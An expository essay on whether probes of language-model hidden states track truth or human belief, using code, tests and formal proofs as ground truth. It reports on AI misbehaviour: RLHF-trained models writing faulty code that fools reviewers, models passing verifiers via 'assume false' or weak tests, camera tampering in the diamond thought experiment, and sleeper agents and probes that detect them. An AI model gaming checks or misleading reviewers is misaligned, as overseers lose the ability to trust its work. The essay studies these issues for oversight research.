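# Using executable code to separate truth-tracking from belief-tracking in model internals

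## The question and the basic tools

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms those lists, step by step, until it can predict the next word. Researchers train small classifiers, called probes, on these numbers to find out what information they carry. Since the early 2020s, many have looked for a pattern in the numbers that differs between true and false statements regardless of what the model outputs. Such a pattern would help people oversee a system whose answers they cannot check. But people supply most of the labels used to train probes, and they mark as true what they believe to be true. A probe that does well on such labels may be responding to truth or to human opinion about it. Using computer programs partly avoids this problem, because anyone can run a program and compare what it does with what it should do.

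### A faulty program that passed review

Binary search, the textbook method for finding an item in a sorted list, checks the middle item, discards the half that cannot contain the target, and repeats. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, described a fault in the binary search he had written for Java's standard library. The program computes the middle position as (low + high) / 2, but a Java integer cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. If low is 1.2 billion and high is 1.3 billion, their sum exceeds that limit and wraps round to −1,794,967,296. Half of that is still negative, and no list has a negative position, so the program stops with an error. The fault appears only on lists of roughly a billion items or more, and it remained in the Java library for about nine years. Jon Bentley's textbook *Programming Pearls* contained the same fault for two decades, although Bentley had proved the program correct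 and then tested it.

Suppose that a reviewer reads this program and approves it. A researcher then gives the program to a language model and applies a probe already trained on thousands of programs labelled "correct" or "faulty". The probe scores the program "correct". The probe may respond to correctness and have made an ordinary mistake on a hard case. Or it may respond to whatever leads reviewers to approve a program, in which case its score is consistent with its training. Both explanations predict the same scores on every program that reviewers judge correctly, so high accuracy on those programs doesn't show which explanation is right.

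### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gave this problem its general form. In the paper's thought experiment, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People judge the predicted footage, and the system carries out actions whose footage looks good to them. Some actions would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, but the footage would look just as good. To predict that footage accurately, the predictor has to represent the swap or the tampering somewhere in its calculations. Christiano and colleagues call such information latent knowledge, and eliciting it means getting the system to report it.

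An obvious remedy is to add a reporter, an extra network component that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train it on scenes they fully understand and hope its answers stay honest on scenes they don't. Christiano and colleagues described two reporters that this training might produce. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms. If the predictor stores what occupies each point in space, the direct translator finds the point that holds the diamond and answers accordingly. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the predicted footage and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

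The training data cannot favour the direct translator, however accurately people label it. Let *t*(*x*) be the true answer for scene *x* and *b*(*x*) the label that a person gives it. In the simplest version, training minimises the number of scenes on which the reporter's answer differs from *b*(*x*). The human simulator reproduces *b*(*x*), so its count is zero. The direct translator reports *t*(*x*), so its count is the number of scenes on which *t*(*x*) and *b*(*x*) differ. If people label 10,000 scenes without error, the two reporters tie at zero. If people mislabel 20 of them, the direct translator's count is 20 and the human simulator's is still zero.

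The choice between the two reporters then depends on something other than the data, such as which is simpler. Christiano and colleagues thought simplicity could favor the human simulator, because a direct translator needs a detailed correspondence between each human concept and the predictor's own way of representing the world, while a human simulator needs only the rough rules by which people reason about objects. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, identifies learning that correspondence as the core difficulty. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) use the same pair of reporters in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* to motivate a method for training models on flawed feedback.

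In scenes that fool human observers, labels that record the real outcome would favour the direct translator over a simulation of those observers. Christiano and colleagues granted this but gave a counterexample in which a person operates the vault, plans a trick that an observer would miss, and labels the scene with what actually happened. A reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, one who checks for every trick a human could devise, also fits these labels. It fails only when the AI uses a trick that rests on facts no human knows. Truth labels therefore rule out a reporter that simulates a particular person with particular knowledge, and any claim that a probe follows "human belief" has to specify whose belief, how much time they had to form it, and which tools they used.

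### Hidden states, probes and directions

A probe is about the simplest reporter one can build. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) explains how a model produces the vectors that a probe reads. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. A series of layers then updates every vector. Each layer uses the current vectors of that token and the tokens before it. The vector for one token after one layer is called a *hidden state*, and this is what the probe reads. Because information flows only forwards through the text, the hidden state at the last token of a program can reflect the whole program, so researchers usually probe at or near the end.

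Researchers also have to choose a layer. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Bürger and colleagues found the middle layers of small models the most informative about truth. Using layer 12 of Meta's small model Llama-3-8B, their classifier told true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy.

A *linear* probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The weights themselves form a vector of the same length, a *direction* in the space of hidden states. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used a direction that requires no optimisation. Average the hidden states of all examples with a positive label to get μ⁺, average those with a negative label to get μ⁻, and subtract:

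θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The score of a new hidden state *h* is the sum θ₁*h*₁ + θ₂*h*₂ + …, which equals the projection of *h* onto θ times the length of θ. That length is the same for every hidden state, so it does not affect the ranking.

Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the average hidden state is (3, 1, 2) for programs labelled "correct" and (1, 2, 2) for programs labelled "faulty". The difference-of-means direction θ is then (2, −1, 0). A new program with hidden state (2.5, 1, 4) scores 2 × 2.5 − 1 × 1 + 0 × 4 = 4. The point halfway between the two averages scores 2.5, so the probe classifies the new program as correct. The third number does not affect the score because it is the same in both averages. The calculation depends on the labels, whether or not they are accurate. If reviewers supplied them, θ points from the average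 program that reviewers rejected to the average program that they approved, and the "correct" average includes the binary search with the overflow fault.

Logistic regression, the common alternative, finds the weights that best separate the labelled examples. Marks and Tegmark showed that if another feature overlaps with truth in the hidden states, logistic regression may tilt its direction away from truth to avoid the interference. Their difference-of-means probes classified about as accurately as logistic regression, and intervening along the difference-of-means directions had more effect on the model's output.

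Researchers often use *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well a score separates two groups. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. If three correct programs score 4, 3 and 1, and two faulty ones score 2 and 0, the correct program scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value near 0 means that the probe separates the groups almost perfectly but ranks them in reverse.

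### Four things a probe may follow

A probe may have picked up any of at least three labels for a program. The *truth label* is what is true of the program, as established by running, testing or verifying it. The *belief label* is what a given person, with given time and tools, judges to be true of it. The *measurement label* is the result of some check, whether right or wrong. The most familiar check is a unit test, a short piece of code that runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. For example, a test of binary search might look for 5 in the list 2, 5, 9 and pass if the program returns the second position.

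A fourth candidate is the model's *own output*, meaning the answer it gives or its verdict when asked whether an answer is right. The following invented cases show how the four can differ.

| Program | Truth label | Belief label | Measurement label | Model's own output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search with the overflow fault, tested on short lists | faulty | correct | pass | "correct" |
| The repaired version, same tests | correct | correct | pass | "correct" |
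| A search that always skips the last item | faulty | faulty | fail | "faulty" |
| The repaired version, with a test that expects the wrong position | correct | correct | fail | "faulty" |

A probe trained only on programs like those in the two middle rows could reach the same accuracy by tracking any of the four columns. Most datasets consist largely of such examples.

Levinstein and Herrmann argued that a probe trained on ordinary sentences learns to predict the label, and that many properties other than truth match the label on sentences that people can label with confidence. Their examples include "Sentence is true and commonly believed" and "Sentence is believed by person X". They also showed that probes do learn properties other than truth. They trained probes on affirmative statements, using a model with 33 billion parameters, and tested them on scientific facts from a topic outside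 the training set. The probes classified these facts with 81 to 83% accuracy, but accuracy on negated versions of such facts fell to between 37 and 41%, which is worse than guessing.

In response to that criticism, Marks and Tegmark ruled out one alternative to truth, the likelihood of the text. In their negated statements about Spanish vocabulary, truth and likelihood had a correlation of −0.89, so a direction for likely text would have failed there. They did not try to rule out belief. They chose statements that were "simple, uncontroversial, and unambiguous", so the model very likely knew the answers, but the truth and belief labels also agreed. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes the "truth" that models encode as consistency with most of the training examples, so an error that most writers share would count as true in that sense.

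Truth and belief need not share a direction. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that a probe for what people of a past era believed was nearly orthogonal to a truth probe. Orthogonal directions are at right angles, like (2, −1, 0) and (1, 2, 0), so moving a hidden state along one does not change its score on the other.

It is just as hard to rule out that a probe tracks the model's own output. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, noted that when a model answers truthfully throughout the training examples, a probe may find the correct answer or "what the model will output". In the middle layers of their models, probes mostly tracked the correct answer even when the model gave a wrong one. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, found a probe that instead tracked the answer the task called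 for. The task was a game in which a model should tell a secret bit, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe fitted only on conversations with allies receives identical labels for the true bit and the answer the task calls for. In conversations with rivals these labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs against them must add up to one. For a model that deceived the rival every time, the probe's AUROC was 0.006 against the truth and therefore 0.994 against the answer the task called for.

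The truth could still be decoded from that model. Probes fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, though they had about twice as many examples and may have read a retained copy of the bit, which the prompt stated outright. Training a probe where the truth and the prescribed answer give identical labels also does not force it to follow the prescribed answer. For two models that gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, probes fitted only on allies still scored 0.815 and 0.969 against the truth.

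Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, looked for the same ambiguity in mathematics problems and questions about films. Lu asked four models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, whether their own answers were right, then compared correct answers that the model rejected with wrong answers that it endorsed. A difference-of-means direction built only from correctness labels should rank the correct answers higher. When Lu built directions on one subject and tested them on the other, they ranked the wrong but endorsed answers higher in all eight comparisons, with AUROCs from 0.567 to 0.874. Building a probe from correctness labels alone therefore does not ensure that it tracks correctness. Lu selected confident judgements on questions that the models sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, so the figures do not measure how often the conflict arises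 in ordinary use.

### Why study the question in code

With ordinary sentences, a researcher can label only what somebody already knows or believes, and the cases that would separate truth from belief are the hardest to label. Running a program gives a result that nobody needs to have predicted. A researcher can run it on an input that exposes a fault, record the failure, and separately ask reviewers whether the program is correct. If they say it is, the result is a disagreement case, which any test that separates truth from belief needs. Small edits produce many such cases. For example, two versions of binary search can differ in one line, look equally sound to a hurried reader and behave differently on a long list. Code also lets a researcher change a check without changing the outcome, or change the outcome while the check still passes, and researchers have rewritten the diamond story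 as Python programs to do this. People still decide what the program should do and which inputs to try. The fault Bloch described went unnoticed because nobody tried a list of a billion items, and Bloch added that testing every possible input is seldom feasible.

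## What execution, tests and proofs establish about a program

Calling a program correct is a claim about every input it might receive, and most mechanical labels cover far less. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example. The task is to write a function, add(x, y), that returns the sum of x and y. The submitted function returns 2*x, but it passes both of the accompanying tests, which check that add(1, 1) equals 2 and add(2, 2) equals 4.

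### Single runs and test suites

A program is deterministic if the same input in the same environment always produces the same output. One run of such a program shows what it does on that input in that environment. Running add(1, 2) returns 2, whatever anyone thinks of the code. A different environment can change the result. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) mentions benchmark tests that could fail spuriously depending on the operating system or Python version.

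Running a program produces an output but does not show whether that output is correct. Some research needs only the results of execution. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2023) labels a model's hidden states with the program's state at each point of its execution, which does not require knowing what the program is for. To label a program correct or faulty, someone has to supply an expected answer, as in a unit test.

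A suite of *n* tests establishes the program's behaviour on *n* inputs. The function that returns 2*x is correct exactly when *x* = *y*, and the suite missed the fault because its author chose equal arguments for both tests. Of the roughly 1.8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of 32-bit integers, only one in 4.3 billion has equal members, so a random pair would almost certainly have exposed the fault. Random inputs would not have exposed the fault in the binary search described earlier, because hardly any method of generating lists produces one with a billion items.

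Random tests give statistical evidence about a program's failure rate. If a program fails on a fraction *p* of the inputs from some source, it passes *n* independent tests from that source with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, this is about 5%, so 300 passes are decent evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. They are not evidence about inputs that the source never produces.

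A failed test is more conclusive than a passed one, because a single failure proves that the program is faulty if the test's expected answer is right. *SWE-ABS* (2026), a method for strengthening benchmark tests, therefore treats passing as necessary but not sufficient for correctness.

### Machine-checked proofs

Formal verification, according to *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026), "establishes that a program satisfies a mathematical specification". Dafny is a programming language with a verifier built in. The programmer writes a postcondition, a statement that must hold when the code finishes, and Dafny tries to prove it for every input. The faulty function looks like this:

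```
method Add(x: int, y: int) returns (r: int)
  ensures r == x + y
{
  r := 2 * x;
}
```

The `ensures` line is the postcondition. Dafny would have to prove that 2*x* = *x* + *y* for all integers *x* and *y*, but no proof exists because *x* = 1 and *y* = 2 give 2 = 3. If the programmer replaces `2 * x` with `x + y`, the proof is immediate and covers infinitely many inputs.

Loops take more work, because the verifier cannot follow every possible number of repetitions. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives the example of adding the whole numbers up to *n*, with the postcondition *s* = *n*(*n* + 1)/2. The programmer also supplies a loop invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass. Here the invariant is *s* = *i*(*i* + 1)/2, where *i* is how many numbers have been added. Dafny checks that this holds at the start, where both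 sides are 0. It then checks that one more pass preserves it, which is true because adding *i* + 1 to *i*(*i* + 1)/2 gives (*i* + 1)(*i* + 2)/2. When the loop stops, *i* equals *n*, so the invariant is the postcondition.

A rejected proof establishes much less than an accepted one, because the program may be right and the invariant missing or too weak. According to *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, a program can also fail to verify as a whole even when each of its proof obligations succeeds in isolation. A failed test establishes that a program has a fault, and a completed proof establishes that it meets its specification, so a researcher who wants dependable labels for both groups needs failing inputs for the faulty programs and proofs for the correct ones.

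The proof also applies to the program only as the verifier models it. Dafny's integers have no upper limit, so (low + high) / 2 cannot overflow there, and a proof that binary search works in Dafny would not carry over to Java, where it can. Verus, a verifier for Rust, does model machine integers. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), which tests how well language models write verified programs, lists overflow as one likely reason they succeeded on 44% of the Verus tasks but 82% of the Dafny tasks.

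### The gap between specification and intention

If the programmer adds the precondition "requires x == y" to the example, Dafny now accepts 2 * x. It also accepts 2 * x if the postcondition merely restates the two tests. Both proofs are valid, but neither shows that the function adds. A proof shows that a program meets a particular specification, and someone still has to read the specification and decide whether it expresses what they wanted. This is much like reviewing code, though the specification is often shorter.

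Formal statements can mislead a reader. In Lean, a system for writing and checking mathematical proofs, division must return a value for every input, so division by zero returns 0 and "1/0 = 0" is a theorem. *MathAdv* (2026) collects "junk theorems" of this sort and tests whether language models can tell if the code compiles. Accuracy ranged from 58% for GPT-5.5 to 4% for the DeepSeek models, because the models mostly judged the statements by their ordinary mathematical meaning, which is absurd.

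Rewarding a model for satisfying the verifier creates a further problem, because the model can earn the reward without writing correct code. In Dafny, for example, the statement "assume false" makes everything after it verify. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) trains models with this kind of reward, but adds a separate audit of the submitted code that can overrule the verifier.

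The expected answers in a test express what a program is intended to do, and they usually come from a reference solution that somebody wrote. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, found defects in 18 (11%) of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks. Ten had wrong logic, five mishandled unusual inputs and three were too slow. One reference, meant to check dates, contained the condition "month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1 or day > 30", which Python reads as "(a 30-day month and day < 1) or day > 30". It therefore rejects the 31st of every month, and none of HumanEval's own tests revealed the error. If the expected answers come from this reference, a correct program is labelled faulty for accepting 31 December.

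More tests do not remove the need for judgement. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) runs the reference programs of HumanEval and MBPP, a similar benchmark, against stronger test suites, and 17 HumanEval programs and 8 MBPP programs fail. A case-by-case examination of the programs set aside in this audit confirmed 19 defects. For 8 programs, the task left the input or the expected answer unspecified, and for 3, the expected output in the stronger suite was wrong. One reference program that had passed the stronger tests was also faulty.

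### How often test labels are wrong

HumanEval came with an average of 9.6 tests per task, which Liu and colleagues raised to 764. They had ChatGPT write difficult inputs, altered those automatically to get many more, and compared each program's outputs with those of a rewritten reference solution. GPT-4's pass rate fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, so about one in seven of the GPT-4 programs that the old tests labelled correct was wrong. Two open models that had ranked no higher than ChatGPT on the old tests overtook it on the new ones. One ChatGPT program was supposed to return the sorted common elements of two lists, but it sorted them and then converted the result to a set, which does not keep the order. The program looks right at first glance and had passed every original test.

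That 2023 work used functions of a few lines, while newer benchmarks such as SWE-bench use real software projects. A model receives a description of a bug or a missing feature and writes a patch (a set of edits to the code). The tests that check the patch come largely from the developers' own fix. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that the benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed, so a patch can break something else unnoticed.

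Recent audits have measured how often code that passes a benchmark's tests fails stricter ones. *SWE-ABS* strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that engineers had screened. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed before, or 20%. For each passing submission, *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had an AI agent compare the code with the task description and write tests for any requirement the code seemed to violate. A test counted only if the reference solution passed it, the submission failed it, and a second agent agreed that the task required the behaviour. These tests refuted 1,545 of 4,487 passing submissions by recent models, or 34.4%. The rate was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified, 29.2% on the harder SWE-bench Pro and 43.5% on DeepSWE, whose tests engineers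 had written to avoid such weaknesses. One DeepSWE submission truncated a compressed file to make it smaller than another, and it passed because the official test compared only the lengths, even though the file no longer decompressed.

The 20% and 7.6% figures for SWE-bench Verified come from different submissions and different standards of proof. Even within one team, a standard is hard to apply consistently. When Yao and colleagues used a less intensive procedure that reused each confirmed test on every submission for the same task, it refuted many more submissions than the full audit did, and the full audit confirmed only about half of those refutations. They attribute most of the disagreement to task descriptions that left a requirement unclear. I think 34.4% is the right order of magnitude for difficult tasks, but the true figure could be well above or below that.

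Tests can also reject programs that work. OpenAI took 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that one of its models often failed and had at least six engineers review each. They found material faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks. In one task, the tests import a function called get_annotation, which the description never names, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. OpenAI selected tasks that looked suspicious, so 59.4% is not the rate for the whole benchmark, but the faulty ones alone make up 16% of its 500 tasks. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated pipeline judged 200 of the benchmark's 731 tasks broken and engineers judged 249 broken. The company withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repairs some tasks and discards others, leaving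 642.

Stricter tests can accept fewer wrong programs but reject more correct ones. Before the main evaluation of *SWE-ABS*, its developers found that 53 of the 500 tasks had new tests tied to details of the reference patch, and had to revise or remove them. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audits another collection and accepts a suspected labelling error only if running code reproduces it. Running code doesn't settle whether the rejected alternative was a reasonable solution, so the audit relies on language models to judge that.

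### What wrong labels do to a probe

Suppose a dataset holds 80 correct programs and 100 faulty ones. Reviewers approve all the correct programs and mistakenly approve 20 of the faulty ones. One idealised probe gives high scores to the correct programs and low scores to the faulty ones, while another gives high scores to whatever reviewers would approve. The probes' measured AUROCs depend on which programs the tests mislabel.

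| Labels from the tests | Truth-tracking probe | Belief-tracking probe |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 20 faulty programs pass, at random | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| The 20 that fool reviewers pass | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Random label errors move both probes' scores towards 0.5, but the better probe still scores higher. If *a* is the share of faulty programs among those labelled correct, *b* is the share of correct programs among those labelled faulty, and *A* is the true AUROC, then the measured AUROC is 0.5 + (1 − *a* − *b*)(*A* − 0.5). With *a* at 34.4%, the rate that Yao and colleagues found, and *b* at zero, a perfect probe would have a measured AUROC of 0.83. When the tests and the reviewers make the same mistakes, the belief-tracking probe gets a perfect score and ranks above the truth-tracking probe, so a researcher who trusted the labels would choose it.

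Training suffers in a similar way. Take the difference-of-means direction, and write μ_c for the average hidden state of the correct programs, μ_s for the 20 convincing faulty ones and μ_o for the 80 obviously faulty ones. With accurate labels the direction is

θ = μ_c − 0.2μ_s − 0.8μ_o

Random errors shorten this vector but, on average, do not turn it. If the 20 convincing programs pass the tests, the direction becomes

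θ = 0.8μ_c + 0.2μ_s − μ_o

The convincing faulty programs now enter with a plus sign. Whatever they have in common, including whatever makes them convincing, raises a program's score.

One reason to expect such overlap is that people write tests for the cases they think of, and a reviewer is likely to think of the same cases. The overflow in binary search went undetected through a proof and years of testing, and the ChatGPT program that lost its ordering looked right and passed the tests. But the audits above counted wrong labels and did not measure how many of the mislabeled programs would also fool a reviewer, so the size of the overlap is unknown.

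### Probes trained on a verifier's verdicts

Most studies that probe for code correctness take their labels from tests. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, count a program as correct if it passes every test. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, uses programming tasks from LiveCodeBench, which Campos et al. also use. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, also rely on test outcomes, with reference solutions "assumed correct by default". One of their two benchmarks is HumanEval, whose original reference solutions had an 11% defect rate.

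The closest experiment to a probe with proof labels is by Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*. Each of their examples contains a short theorem, a candidate proof, an English rationale and a verdict from Lean's kernel, which checks proofs. They made faulty proofs by altering correct ones, for instance by citing the commutativity of multiplication in a theorem about addition. They trained GPT-2, a small and old model, with an extra loss term that shaped the hidden states of a chosen stretch of text so that a linear classifier could predict the verdict from them. The classifier reached 100% accuracy with the extra term and stayed between 49% and 51% without it.

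This does not show that an ordinary model lacks the information. The extra term also trains the classifier, so chance accuracy without the term may only mean that the classifier never learned anything. The 100% accuracy also does not show what GPT-2 represented beforehand, because the training changed the hidden states to raise that accuracy.

In the same experiment, Ananthula and Kumarappan tested truth-tracking more directly by pairing correct proofs with rationales that described a failure, and broken proofs with rationales that described a success. They used a classifier that read the hidden states of the rationale. Its predictions matched the rationale every time and the proof's real status 1% of the time. Its training labels came from the kernel and contained no human error, but the rationale had matched the kernel's verdict throughout training, so the classifier learned to predict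 the verdict from the rationale.

*Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* also uses verdicts from Lean, but it trains whole models to predict them, which again leaves open what an existing model represents. No study seems to have probed an unchanged pretrained model for whether a program meets a formally verified specification. *A benchmark for vericoding* provides materials for such a study, with specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean and models' attempts to satisfy them. The successful attempts could serve as correct programs. Each failed attempt would need a failing input before anyone could label it faulty, since some may be correct programs with unfinished proofs.

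## What people believe about programs and where they are wrong

To find disagreement cases, a researcher needs to know what people believe about each program, and needs enough programs on which they are mistaken.

### Whose belief, and under what conditions

A student with ten minutes and an engineer with an hour and a debugger may disagree about the same program. A usable belief label therefore specifies who judged the program, how long they had, which tools they used and what question they answered.

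Experiments differ widely on all four. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked students whether programs written by a language model were correct. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid OpenAI contractors to review such programs. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked about postconditions written as Python assertions rather than the programs themselves.

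| Experiment | Reviewers | Time per item | Tools | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10 students | 10-minute limit | writing tests, running the program | decide whether a program is correct |
| McAleese and colleagues, code review | contractors, median 5 years of Python | median of about 50 minutes | running code, reference manuals | list a program's faults |
| McAleese and colleagues, contest problems | the same pool | 20-minute limit | no running of code | pick the working program from a pair |
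| Kaufman and colleagues | 86 programmers, two-thirds professional | average of 134 seconds | online questionnaire | decide whether an assertion fits a function |

The way a study collects answers also affects the beliefs it records. Wen and colleagues recorded confidence in five steps from 0% to 100% and counted anything above 50% as approval, so "unsure" counted as a rejection. They warn that the stated confidence is not a probability, and their payments encouraged students to overstate it. At full confidence, they paid $9 for a right verdict and $1 for a wrong one. At 75% confidence, they paid $4 and $2. A student who thought a verdict 60% likely to be right could therefore expect 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 1 = $5.80 by claiming full confidence, but only $3.20 by claiming 75%.

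A belief label also records only the judgement, not the reasoning behind it. Gopstein, Fayard and colleagues (2020), in *Thinking Aloud about Confusing Code*, had programmers talk while working out what code does, and observed that whether an answer is correct does not establish whether the programmer understood the code.

A belief label is *collected* if a person judged the program, and *simulated* if a rule or model predicts what people would say about it. Wen and colleagues needed a simulated label because they had too few human verdicts to train a language model on. Reviewers in their pilot wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues chose a rule that approves any program that passes the problem's two simplest tests. The simplest tests are the ones that the most programs from the untrained model passed.

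They then checked this rule against collected verdicts. The rule predicted a reviewer's verdict (correlation 0.59) almost as well as another reviewer's verdict did (0.63), and better than the truth label did (0.49).

A rule that accepts any program that passes the two simplest tests can make only one kind of mistake, which is accepting an incorrect program. It never rejects a program whose truth label is "correct", because a program that passes every test also passes the two simplest. Real reviewers sometimes do reject correct programs. The rule's labels also come from test results rather than from people's beliefs, so a probe that matched them might have picked up only whether programs pass easy tests.

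### Training a model to satisfy simple tests

Wen and colleagues used the simulated label to study whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly, makes wrong answers more convincing. Their problems came from APPS, a set of algorithmic programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. They treated passing all of a problem's tests as the truth label, though this label shares the weaknesses of any test suite. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate the reference solutions, then rewarded it for programs that passed the two simplest tests.

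Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged programs from before and after the reward training, without knowing which was which. Wen and colleagues had hired twenty students and dropped those who were careless or who cheated, for example by submitting answers that read like ChatGPT's. The comparison covered 250 problems.

After the model's training, the students approved 14.3 percentage points more of its programs, but the programs were correct only slightly more often. The students' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. On problems that both versions of the model got wrong, the false positive rate (the share of faulty programs that students approved) rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Nine of the ten students made more errors on the trained model's programs, although they spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and wrote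 slightly more tests.

The students' explanations suggest how this happened. Faulty programs from the untrained model typically failed the first test a student wrote, while those from the trained model could pass all three to five. On one problem, the trained model's program passed every test the student tried but only 26.8% of the APPS tests, while the untrained model's program failed a student's first test despite passing 58.3% of the APPS tests. The trained model also wrote longer, more convoluted loops and conditions with fewer helper functions, so students gave up on following the logic and relied on tests. And it wrote less of the code that students checked first, such as expressions that might read past the end of a list.

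On 160 of the problems, rewarding the model for passing all the tests raised correctness, but it raised approval and false positives much less than the two-test reward did. This suggests that the gap between the easy tests and the full tests caused the larger increases, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that the training setup was faulty. The software cut off the descriptions of about a third of the programming problems. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have pushed the model towards denser, less readable code. Most of their criticism concerns a parallel experiment on reading comprehension. When they repaired one version of it, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% instead of leaving it flat. They did not rerun the programming experiment or repeat any of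 the human judgements.

Their objection weakens the claim that ordinary training produces misleading programs. It matters much less for using the study as a source of belief labels, because the students did approve those faulty programs, whatever led the model to write them. The percentages come from one small 2024 model and ten students, so they should not be applied to current systems.

### The probe that failed

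Wen and colleagues also tried to catch the misleading programs with a probe, using the method from Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024). A sleeper agent is a model that researchers have trained to misbehave, for instance by writing code with security holes, when a trigger appears in its prompt. Anthropic built directions from generic pairs of exchanges, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered once with "yes" and once with "no". The resulting detectors reached AUROCs above 99%, although the pairs contained no information about the trigger or the bad behaviour.

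Wen and colleagues based their version of the probe on the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answers "no" and "yes". They replaced the simple projection with a small neural network, tried many layers and training settings, and reported the best result. The probe still worked on the sleeper agent, but it did little better than guessing on the programs from their own model.

The model's hidden states may still have contained information about which programs were correct. This probe learned to distinguish two answers to a question about helpfulness. It was not trained on correct and faulty programs, and there is no particular reason why the distinction it learned should correspond to a mistake in a loop.

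A probe can miss information that the hidden states contain. Suppose the yes/no pairs yield the direction (2, −1, 0), every correct program has the hidden state (1, 2, 5), and every faulty one has (1, 2, 1). Both score 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0, so the AUROC is 0.5. A difference-of-means probe trained on the truth labels would find the direction (0, 0, 4) and separate the programs perfectly. Replacing the projection with a neural network doesn't help if using the third number doesn't improve the network's fit to its training examples.

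The explanation for probes' success on sleeper agents does not apply to the model that Wen and colleagues trained either. According to Anthropic, a sleeper agent's hidden states strongly represent whether a prompt will trigger the bad behaviour, so a probe can detect this without assessing the code. Wen and colleagues' model had no trigger. It was rewarded in the same way on every problem, and it wrote both correct and incorrect programs. Testing whether it represented which programs were correct would require training a probe on the truth labels of some of them and testing it on the others.

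### Misreading code and specifications

People also misjudge code that no model has optimised to pass their tests. In *Understanding misunderstandings in source code*, Gopstein, Iannacone and colleagues (2017) looked for the smallest patterns that make programmers misread a program, which they called *atoms of confusion*. For example, the line `R = 3 + V1++` adds the old value of V1 to 3 and only then increases V1 by one. If V1 starts at 2, R becomes 5, but a hurried reader may answer 6. Writing the addition and the increase as separate statements prevents this misreading without changing what the program does. In an experiment with 73 participants, code with these patterns led to significantly more misunderstanding than equivalent code without them. Another experiment, with 43 participants, tested the effect of removing the patterns from larger programs.

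In *Atoms of Confusion in Java*, Langhout and Aniche (2021) repeated the work with 132 computer science students, who were 2.7 to 56 times more likely to make mistakes on code containing some of the patterns. *Prevalence of Confusing Code in Software Projects* (2018) finds one of the patterns every 23 lines on average in 14 popular C and C++ projects, and a strong correlation between the patterns and bug fixes.

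Such misreadings make unusually clean disagreement cases. The question is what the program outputs, so running it once settles the truth without anyone having to specify the program's purpose. A confusing snippet and its clearer equivalent also have the same correct answer, so any difference in people's answers must come from how the code is written.

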